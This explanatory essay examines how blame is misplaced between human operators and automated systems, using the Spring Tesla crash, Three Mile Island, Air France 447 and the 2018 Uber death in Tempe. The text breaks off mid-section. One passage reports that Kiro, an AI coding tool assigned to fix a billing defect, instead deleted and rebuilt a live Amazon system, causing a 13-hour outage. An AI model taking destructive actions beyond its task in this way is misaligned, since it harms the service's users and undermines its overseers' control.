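# Misplaced Blame Between People and Machines in Reports of Automation Failures

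## What misplaced blame means and how it could be counted

In accidents that involve automation, misplaced blame means holding an operator responsible for what a machine did, or a machine responsible for what people did. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the automated system at the time. When a partly automated system, such as an aircraft, car, power plant or software service, harms somebody, police, companies and journalists tend to name a cause within days, often before anyone has examined the machine's records. If better evidence later contradicts what they said about the person or the machine, their report was a misattribution.

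Either people or machines can be wrongly blamed. Less than two weeks after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to "Human Error". The operators had made serious mistakes, but a valve had also jammed open and, as the anthropologist Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*, the instruments gave them wrong information about the cooling water. In 2021, a Tesla hit a tree in Spring, Texas, and two men died. Suspicion fell on the car because police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) later concluded in *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* that the probable cause was the driver's speeding and loss of control, owing to alcohol and two sedating antihistamines.

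### Cause, control, blame and liability

"Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things: what caused the harm, who had control, who deserves moral blame, and who is legally liable. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) builds on the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and offers tests for telling these meanings apart. It lists causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, and treats control as a condition of moral responsibility. Any account of automation should list control separately, because automation can take control away from the person who still has the job title.

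Causation is the easiest test to pass. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without it. Many people can pass this test at once, and so can a machine or a storm.

Control means that someone could, in practice, have acted otherwise. A person can have a duty to intervene without being able to do so. Porter and colleagues give the example of a person required to take over instantly from an automated vehicle, which they consider unrealistic.

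Moral blame requires that a person caused the outcome, had control, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a duty or an ordinary standard of care. Porter and colleagues hold that no present AI system can meet these conditions, since it cannot choose to act differently. "The algorithm did it" may therefore be true as a statement about causation, but it does not identify which people or institutions should answer for the result.

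Legal liability has its own rules. To prove negligence in a common-law country, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. Criminal liability usually also requires a mental element such as intention or recklessness. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that this vicarious responsibility needs no causal contribution from the party who bears it, whereas Porter and colleagues list causation as a condition of liability. Both can be right if someone must have caused the harm but a different party can owe the money.

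Journalists confused these questions when they covered the end of the Spring investigation. The Dallas Express told readers that Tesla had been "cleared of liability", and the technology site Engadget wrote that Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was "not at fault". A probable cause is a formal finding about causation. It does not settle liability or moral fault, and a court could reach its own view of both. According to Porter and colleagues, NHS England advises its patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people hear blame in it.

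### Three kinds of error

The best-known mistake is to blame the operator for the system's failure. The operator is close to the harm, is easy to identify, and usually did fail to do something. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. She points out that "human error" in accident reports generally means the operator's error, although a mistake by the people who designed the controls is also human error.

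Police and reporters can also blame the system for people's decisions, as they did at first in Spring. Those people may be operators, but they may also be managers who set a target, engineers who switched off a safeguard, or officials who acted on bad information. Porter and colleagues warn that a company can use its system's complexity and independence to avoid blame. Blaming the operator can also protect the company, so opposite accounts of an accident may both leave out the company's role.

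The third error is to credit the system with work done by hidden operators, people whose labor goes unseen when a company describes its service as automated. This error often involves no accident, so no investigator corrects the record. It still affects blame, because people who do not know that a human was making the decisions will attribute a later failure to the machine and take a long run of successes as evidence of what the machine can do.

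### From the scene to a statistic

Accounts of car crashes depend on which features were on, and the standards body SAE International sorts those features into six levels. In its *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), Level 0 covers warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. Level 1 is either lane centering or adaptive cruise control, which manages speed, and Level 2 is both at once. At Levels 0 through 2 the human is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. From Level 3 up, the automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is on, though at Level 3 a person must take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no such backup within set conditions, and a Level 5 system could drive everywhere. The levels describe what a feature does and what the driver must do, but they do not assign fault.

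Autopilot is a Level 2 system that needs both cruise control and a steering function called Autosteer. On April 17, 2021, the Tesla in Spring traveled about 550 feet from the driver's home, left the road at a curve and burned. One body was in the front passenger seat and the other was in the back. A relative said the driver might have jumped into the back seat. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms drawn mostly from press coverage, police inferred from the positions of the bodies that no one had been driving, overlooking the possibility that the driver had moved. Fortune (2023) reported that the NTSB eventually concluded the driver had apparently moved to the back after hitting the air bag.

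The inference came to seem more certain after officials spoke. The local constable told The Wall Street Journal that the investigation was "not complete yet", but a Houston television station reported that investigators were "100 percent certain" that the driver's seat was empty. The AI Incident Database also preserves the station's account.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had been off. On an earnings call about a week later, the company added that adaptive cruise control had been on and had brought the car to 30 mph. Forbes' *Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2021) described that statement as partly unclear. The logs gave Tesla better evidence than the police had, but the company had an obvious interest in the answer. Tesla was right about Autopilot. The NTSB (2021) tested a similar car on the same street and found that Autosteer was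 not available there. In a later update, the NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats had been occupied at the time of the crash.

News coverage had by then spread the police account. In the first sentence of the Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021), the reporter noted that nobody yet knew whether driver assistance had been in use. The headline omitted this caveat. A Fox Business item referred to what deputies believed was a driverless Tesla "on Autopilot", which turned a report of an empty seat into a claim that the system was switched on and controlling the car.

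The crash then entered the AI Incident Database as *Incident 337*. The entry's title describes a Tesla "on ACC" (adaptive cruise control), and its summary describes the car as reportedly traveling on cruise control at high speed. Those two details do not fit together. According to Engadget's account of the NTSB findings, the car accelerated from 39 to 67 mph shortly before the impact, but the car site InsideEVs reported that cruise control could not exceed 30 mph on that road in the NTSB's tests. The entry lists nine news reports, all from 2021, and no NTSB finding.

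Editors can follow their rules and still end up with such an entry. Atherton and McGregor (2026) state in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that the database records public allegations and does not independently adjudicate every factual claim. Editors rank official documents highest as sources, but among reports of similar quality they prefer the earliest one without a paywall, and notes on later developments are optional. The guide does include a but-for test, which is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The Spring crash would probably fail this test on the NTSB's evidence. The guide also defines an "AI system" broadly enough to include human operators and workflows. That definition is sensible for studying whole organizations, but it makes the database a poor source for cleanly separating the roles of people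 and machines.

Once incidents are counted, the total doesn't show doubts about individual cases. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) ranks Tesla first among companies deploying the systems in the database, with 39 incidents, or 6 percent. Incident 337 names Tesla as deployer, so it belongs in a count by company whatever caused the crash. A machine-made label on the same entry gives a human as the main cause, so a count by cause would add the crash to the total for human error. Neither count would measure faults in Tesla's software. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* recommends regular audits for misclassified entries, and an analyst who knew the error rates in both directions could correct a total arithmetically.

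### What a true rate would need

Calculating how often blame is misplaced requires first choosing a set of reports, such as every news story about a fatal crash with driver assistance engaged in one country in one year, or every entry in a database on a given date. The choice greatly affects the answer. The OECD lists about 19,672 AI incidents and hazards in its news-based monitor, while *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, put the AI Incident Database at just over 1,200 in 2025. Whoever chooses the set must also decide whether ten outlets repeating the same police statement count as one error or ten. To catch hidden human operators, the set would have to include descriptions of systems that worked.

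Each report in the set then needs an independent finding to compare it with, and these findings are the hardest part of the count to obtain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases hold only what people have published or volunteered, while developers keep the activity logs and know how their systems work. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, accept that some uncertainty about causes is unavoidable and note that entries on vehicle crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell one failure from another. Even the NTSB is not wholly independent of the companies it investigates. According to Engadget, it relied on information from Tesla for its account of the car's final acceleration.

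The counters would also need a rule for cases with several causes, such as two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Ford cars in a hands-free Level 2 mode struck stationary vehicles. For the San Antonio crash, the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the probable cause as the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction that stemmed from overreliance on the automation. It lists as contributing factors the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the stopped car, and the position of that car, whose driver may have stopped in the lane because of alcohol. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB also cited a design decision by Ford, whose system permitted excessive speed in a work zone.

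Suppose a newspaper had written that Ford's automation caused the San Antonio crash. If only the probable cause counts, the newspaper blamed the wrong party. If any contributing factor counts, it was right. If a report must mention every factor, it was incomplete, as was almost all other coverage. A researcher could defend any of these rules, but has to choose one before looking at the reports. Otherwise, the researcher's sympathies will influence the measured rate of misplaced blame.

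Counting only the cases that someone has investigated would give a poor sample. The NTSB investigates a small fraction of road crashes, and no comparable body examines most harms from chatbots or hiring software. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and found that most lacked official investigation reports. It also warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

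The bias could make an estimate too high or too low. Elish expects operators to absorb blame right after highly publicized accidents. Those accidents are also the most likely to attract investigators, so the investigated cases may contain more errors than usual. But when nobody investigates a mistaken report, the error goes undetected and the report is treated as correct.

Suppose investigators check 50 of 1,000 reports and find 20 wrong. The error rate among the checked reports is 40 percent, but the rate among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2 percent, if every unchecked report is right, to 97 percent, if every unchecked report is wrong. To narrow that range, investigators would have to choose some of their cases at random, including dull ones, or someone would have to show that the checked reports resemble the rest.

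## Three Mile Island and Air France 447: operators who took the blame

In the 2019 paper that set out the idea of the moral crumple zone, Elish discussed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 thirty years later. She argued that the operators served as moral crumple zones in both cases. She offered no new facts about either accident, but examined how officials and journalists divided the responsibility, which readers can check against what investigators found.

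### What the control room showed

The accident at Three Mile Island began at 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that draws heat from the reactor's own cooling loop. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started, but workers testing the backup system two days earlier had left its valves closed. Pressure in the cooling loop rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. When the pressure fell, the valve stuck open instead of closing, and the reactor lost cooling water through it for more than two hours.

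The operators believed the valve had closed. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found later that year that the indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators were also watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling loop, because they had learned to keep that level within limits and feared filling the system completely. But the level in the tank can rise while the reactor is losing water if a relief valve is stuck open. When emergency pumps came on automatically, the operators, concerned about the high level, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was no longer under water, and more than a third of the core melted.

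Little else in the room would have corrected them quickly. Over 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, several instruments went off scale, and the printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

The commission found that the operators had failed to heed other signs of the open valve, and that the core would have escaped damage despite the stuck valve if they had left the emergency pumps alone. But it also found that others had known about this danger. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there had also wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that at full power the same event could well have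 uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised related concerns. Nobody sent the power companies clear instructions. An operator at Three Mile Island had also complained about the control room after an incident in 1978, but the company changed nothing.

The commission's first finding was that human, institutional and mechanical failures together caused the accident. Elish objects to the commissioners' statement early in the report that the equipment was good enough that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. She thinks this contrasted fallible people with sound machinery, even though the commissioners also described problems throughout the plant's management. The phrase could cover managers, engineers and regulators, but newspaper readers were unlikely to take it that way.

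An Associated Press story from May 1979, about an earlier official report, ran under the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident". According to its first paragraph, the operators had unintentionally made a small accident much worse because they did not know what the reactor was doing. The reporter explained only at the end that poorly designed control rooms often leave operators in that position. The opening was accurate and hinted at the instruments, but a reader who stopped there would have learned very little about why the operators made the mistake.

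The press therefore gave the operators too large a share of the blame. Cutting the flow was a cause of the meltdown, but so were the jammed valve, the misleading light and the warnings that nobody passed on. The commission's findings are consistent with the claim that operators erred, but they contradict the claim that the accident was "primarily" due to human error, if "human error" means only the errors of the people on shift that morning.

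### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on May 31, 2009, with 228 people on board. In its Airbus A330, a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot moves a stick and computers move the control surfaces. In the usual mode, called normal law, the computers override any command that would stall the aircraft. A stall happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The automation also relies on airspeed readings from Pitot tubes, small probes that face into the airflow.

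More than three and a half hours into the flight, while the captain was out of the cockpit, ice crystals probably blocked the probes. The speed measurements stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to alternate law, which lacks stall protection. The times below come from the *Final Report* (2012) of the BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
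|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust. The copilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up. |
| 2:10:16 | The other copilot says they have "lost the speeds". |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display becomes correct again, after 29 seconds. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot sets takeoff thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
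| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot pushes the nose down, and soon the warning starts again. |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

All three speed displays were correct again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the stall lasted until impact. The crew never diagnosed it, perhaps partly because the stall warning went silent when the angle of the wings became so extreme that the computers rejected the readings. Lowering the nose, the right response, brought the readings back into range and set the alarm off again. As Elish notes, the design of the controls also kept each copilot from feeling what the other was doing with his stick, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

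Elish suggests that years of monitoring automated aircraft had weakened the copilots' manual skills. The personnel records in the BEA report show that one of the copilots had a lot of experience on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat had 4,479 hours on it, far more than the captain's 1,747, while the one in the right seat had 807. All three had little recorded training for this emergency. Each copilot's record lists one simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed, and the captain's lists two, one of them from 1997.

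### What the investigators found and what readers were told

The BEA states at the front of its report that it does not apportion blame or liability. Its summary lists six events that led to the crash. One is the inconsistent airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnection that followed. The other five concern the crew: inappropriate control inputs, failure to connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, late and insufficient correction of the flight path, failure to recognize the approaching stall, and failure to diagnose the stall once it began. The 41 safety recommendations are much broader, covering pilot training, cockpit design, certification and the oversight of airlines.

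CNN's headline was "Final Air France crash report says pilots failed to react swiftly". Elish treats the story as typical of American coverage and points out that the reporter left an important fact to the second half: Airbus already knew that these probes could ice up, and replacements had begun, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Her criticism of the story's order is fair, but the investigators also emphasized the pilots, since five of the six events in their summary are about them.

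Other outlets emphasized different parts of the same report. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), in the aviation trade press, listed the blocked probes first and the control inputs second, as the BEA did. Flying's *The Final Chapter* told pilots that almost all the events involved crew training and expectations, which makes the people who trained the crew part of the explanation. One CNN story is not enough to establish which of these versions most of the public read.

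Courts have disagreed about the crash for longer than the investigation lasted. Air France and Airbus fought each other as well as the victims' families. *Crash du Rio-Paris* (Trevidic, 2015) reports that in 2015 a Paris court annulled, on procedural grounds, an expert report that Airbus had requested and that found the crew had reacted inappropriately. In 2023 a lower court acquitted both companies. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) says the court found that they had been imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident.

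In May 2026 the Paris appeals court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026) convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' errors had broken the chain of causation, and held that Airbus had contributed indirectly but certainly to the situation that made the deaths possible. It faulted Air France for missing and unsuitable training. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Each company received the maximum fine of 225,000 euros. Both said they would appeal, and Airbus (2026) noted that the judgment contradicted the prosecutors' submissions and the conclusions of the judges who had dismissed the case in 2019.

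AFP also reported that the appeals court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is easier to understand as a finding about criminal liability, meaning that the pilots' mistakes did not relieve the companies of responsibility for failing to prepare them. It would be hard to reconcile with the BEA's list if it were a statement about what physically caused the crash.

The 2012 coverage less clearly misplaced the blame. Investigators recovered the flight recorders in May 2011, and the account of those four minutes has been settled since the BEA's final report. The courts have disagreed mostly about how much weight to give decisions that people at Airbus and Air France made before the flight.

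### How control and responsibility come apart

Elish's explanation starts with engineers giving machines more and more of the work while promoters present the machines as safer than people. In 1986 an aviation expert told a Minneapolis newspaper that the computers in the Airbus A320, the first fly-by-wire airliner, would protect people from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Formal responsibility stays with the person. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, however much of the flight the computers handle.

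When something fails, the automation returns control to a person who has spent hours watching it and must now understand an unusual problem within seconds. Human-factors researchers have found that pilots' awareness generally falls as automation increases, and that unused skills fade. If the person fails, investigators find a human mistake near the end of the sequence of events. The autopilot disconnected as designed, so it did not malfunction by the standards regulators used to certify it. Elish writes that "the only possible malfunction, systemically, is the human pilot".

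This describes Air France 447 well and Three Mile Island less well. The reactor's emergency pumps started automatically and were working correctly until the operators overrode them; they never handed over control. In both accidents, the people with formal authority had a poor understanding of the machine. Elish also notes that the reactor operators lacked the information or authority to put things right, whereas the pilots had enough information but were badly placed to act on it.

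Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, had already traced the same split through American aviation law. They cite federal certification guidance under which a pilot who notices an autopilot malfunction must have three seconds to begin correcting it in climb, cruise or descent, and one second during approach. They knew of no studies supporting those figures. The guidance covers small aircraft and would not have applied to an A330, but it shows how a regulator can define a machine as working on the assumption that a person will successfully correct its malfunctions.

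Lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), an airliner had hit a mountain, and the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The court held that a warning in the manufacturer's manual was sufficient protection. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the wake of a jet, and the court blamed the pilot for not using the autopilot, which it believed would have corrected for the turbulence. Aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers.

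Elish and Hwang conclude from this history that the operator often becomes a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs liability for actions that many people and machines shared. A 2016 conference abstract, in the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, used "liability sponges" and "moral crumple zones" as alternatives. By 2019 Elish mainly used "moral crumple zone", which adds the claim that blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

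The court cases only partly support the idea of the operator as a liability sponge. In *Klein* the autopilot was off, so the court was not excusing a machine that had failed. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968) an autopilot did malfunction and a passenger was hurt, but the appeals court put the burden of proof on the airline. An airline is an operator in the commercial sense, but making it pay is quite different from ruining a pilot. Piper Aircraft, a manufacturer, lost another case because there was good evidence that the autopilot had malfunctioned. Elish and Hwang call the early cases mixed, and they observe that crashes destroy most of the evidence and that electronic faults are harder to prove than mechanical ones. These difficulties could protect manufacturers in court even if judges had no bias against pilots.

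Accident statistics need similar care. Elish and Hwang report that the NTSB attributed most US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 to pilots or crew, during a period of growing automation. Some of those findings may well have been too narrow. In a 1934 case, investigators gave pilot error as the probable cause of a crash after both engines failed, although a fuel gauge had not worked properly. But we would also expect pilot error to account for a large share of accidents if better machinery had eliminated many other kinds. The share can rise without any change in how often pilots make mistakes or how fairly investigators treat them.

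### How far two cases can carry the claim

Elish chose accidents that illustrate the moral crumple zone, a concept she calls a provocation. She focuses mainly on American perceptions and says that moral crumple zones do not appear in every automated system, but she does not estimate how often they do. Her evidence about perceptions consists of headlines and quotations, which show what some journalists wrote but not whom readers blamed. Other researchers have since studied that question in experiments.

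Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. When a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine could release radiation while indicating that it had not. The New York Times blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish thinks the technicians escaped blame because they had no way to see the fault, and because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Both explanations are plausible, but two accidents and one machine are too few cases to show which explanation mattered or whether the Therac-25 is an exception.

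It is harder to decide how much control an operator had. Elish writes that the Air France pilots should have had the knowledge and time to recover from the stall, which she calls a relatively simple problem. A critic could say that people who fail to fix a problem they can fix have made an ordinary error, and that blaming them is no misattribution. Elish would reply that training, displays and long hours of monitoring had reduced what the pilots could do in practice. The disagreement is over whether control means only having a working stick and enough altitude, or also having the preparation to use them. The pilots had control in the first sense for at least a minute or two, but they may have had very little in the second sense, which is the one that matters for moral blame.

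Blaming the operators also did not protect the technology for long. Elish herself notes that Three Mile Island profoundly shaped the American nuclear industry, and the presidential commission criticized the manufacturer and the regulator within the year. Airbus has been criminally convicted in the Air France case, though the conviction is under appeal. Elish's claim is strongest for the days and months after an accident, and she applied it to the safety driver in the fatal 2018 Uber test car crash while that case was still new.

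### Credit for the accidents that never happen

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, extend the idea from blame to credit. They argue that operators also do the routine corrective work that prevents most failures, and that the AI system then gets the credit for being reliable. They add that a company can use a required human sign-off as a legal shield if the reviewer lacks the information, the time or the authority to refuse. This list also applies to older automation, since the operators at Three Mile Island lacked good information and the Air France pilots had very little time.

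Medsker and Virmani's main example is an outage at Amazon in December 2025. Kiro, an AI coding tool, was assigned to fix a defect in a billing service and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system. The service was down for 13 hours for customers in mainland China. Amazon called it "user error" because the engineer's permissions were broader than they should have been. Medsker and Virmani say no human could have prevented the failure, which is too strong, because somebody could have given the tool narrower permissions beforehand, as they themselves recommend. They argue more convincingly that Amazon's description drew attention to one engineer's permissions and away from the decision to let the tool make such changes without a second person's approval.

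Medsker and Virmani argue for their claim about credit but do not measure how many corrections operators make. If they are right, accident records are biased against people, and better investigations cannot fix this, because a successful correction usually leaves no accident to investigate. At Davis-Besse, a rare case where a record survives, the relief valve stuck open just as it did at Three Mile Island, and the operators made the same mistake with the pumps. But the reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and about 20 minutes later someone closed a backup valve.

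## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

Operators of Uber's test cars had a simpler task than the Air France pilots. They had to watch the road and brake if the computer didn't. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of these cars, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental automated driving system, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator or "safety driver", was alone in the car. Uber required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

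### The last six seconds

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data and camera footage to reconstruct its approach to the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down toward the bottom of the center console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet ahead. The system classifies her as a vehicle. |
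| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detects her. The system now classifies her as "other", an unknown object, and predicts that she will stay still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and "other". |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane. |
| 1.5 | She is "other" again and partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. |
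| 1.2 | She is a bicycle again, directly in the car's path. The system recognizes an emergency but holds back from braking. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the system begins a plan to slow gradually. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel. The car is traveling at 39 mph. |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never correctly predicted her path. It based its predictions partly on an object's earlier positions, which it discarded whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new object. The software was also designed to predict that bicycles and vehicles in a lane would travel along it. Uber's engineers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch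 for them.

Uber had also restricted the system's braking. If avoiding a collision required slowing at more than 7 meters per second squared (about 0.7 g), or braking very abruptly, the system waited one second in case of a false alarm, without alerting the operator. It then braked as hard as Uber allowed only if this would prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even if braking harder would have made the impact less severe.

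The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but Uber disabled it whenever the experimental system was driving. Uber and Volvo said that the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated the crash, its factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her path and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, re-created the scene on a closed course and found that the same model could avoid the dummy or slow significantly before hitting it.

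Vasquez had put a phone in the center console before setting out, and a television show streamed on her account throughout the drive. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving looking down toward the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the street where the crash later happened. She told the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The expert witness Marc Green writes in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, that she said she was using the messaging app Slack for work. The streaming records cannot prove that she was watching the show. She was not watching the road in either case, but if she was reading work messages, Uber would share responsibility for the distraction.

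### How Uber came to rely on one person

Until the fall of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat ready to take over while the other noted events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which let the company run more cars. Vasquez, who had started her training as a note-taker, began working alone that October. Fortune (2019) reported that General Motors' self-driving affiliate, Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that the second person had provided another chance to notice hazards and had reminded the driver what the job required.

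Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Managers still knew before the crash that operators were using phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phone use and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber gave her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The testing unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

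### Accounts of the crash

The day after Herzberg's death, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been hard to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Moir thought Uber was probably not at fault. Vasquez gave police a similar account, saying that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). These statements put most of the responsibility on the pedestrian and left out Uber's decisions.

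Herzberg did cross illegally, and the NTSB thought methamphetamine might have impaired her judgment. Signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the median had a brick pattern that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

Police then released video from the car. In the outside footage, Herzberg appears out of darkness about two seconds before the impact. NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than it looks in the recording. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph could see a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. That officer knew to look for someone, so the test does not show when a driver at normal speed would have noticed Herzberg, but it does contradict the idea that darkness hid her.

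Footage from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down. Green thinks those few seconds persuaded people that she alone was to blame. The video does not show the disabled brakes, the one-second delay or the decision to remove the second operator. More than five years later, the Fox News headline *Uber driver behind the wheel in fatal self-driving vehicle crash pleads guilty* still called her the driver, and the line beneath it described her looking at her phone.

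In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of Yavapai County, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and returned the case for further investigation of the driver. She had taken over the case because of a conflict of interest in the county that includes Tempe. According to Visual Expert, Green's website, some critics attributed Arizona's lenience toward Uber to economics. Polk's decision, made months before the NTSB published its findings, concerned criminal liability and did not rule out that Uber's choices contributed to the death.

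The NTSB's factual findings drew attention to those choices that November. KPBS (2019) began its story with the system's failure to recognize a jaywalking pedestrian, and Fortune reported that Uber had cut back to one operator and had no safety plan. Two weeks later the board announced that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone".

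The board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of protection against "automation complacency" as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The braking decisions appear in the board's findings, but the statement of cause covers them only under risk assessment. The first sentence of that statement mentions the phone but not Uber. Yet the board addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, the state, an association of motor vehicle officials or Uber.

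Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* explains that the felony could become a misdemeanor if she completed probation, and that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury heard arguments about what an attentive operator could have done or how much Uber's decisions should have reduced her responsibility.

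*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Carl Macrae, 2022) describes Uber's part more fully, drawing on 48 public reports on the crash, including NTSB documents, Uber's safety reviews and investigative journalism. Macrae identified five sources of risk (structural, organizational, technological, epistemic and cultural) and divided them into 24 patterns. One pattern, "learning lag", means running a system faster than its developers can study its failures. A few days before the crash, an Uber manager had worried about this and advised colleagues not to drive the cars more than necessary.

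Uber told the NTSB that it limited braking because it was worried about false alarms. Macrae adds another possible motive, citing press reports that in November 2017 the company set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride and removed emergency braking a few days later. The two explanations are compatible, since false alarms also make a ride uncomfortable.

Macrae's 24 patterns are not separate causes, because he uses the cut to one operator to illustrate three of them. He calls the framework provisional and does not try to rank the patterns by how much they contributed to the crash. He mentions the streaming in his summary of the crash, but an operator's decision to use a phone is not one of his patterns. His analysis is therefore useful for preventing another crash, but it cannot settle how much responsibility Vasquez bore.

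### The dispute over "automation complacency"

The NTSB uses "automation complacency" to mean poor monitoring of an automated system, typically one that rarely fails. It cites research on industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation, and concludes that people are very poor at watching automation for failures. It describes Vasquez's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of this complacency.

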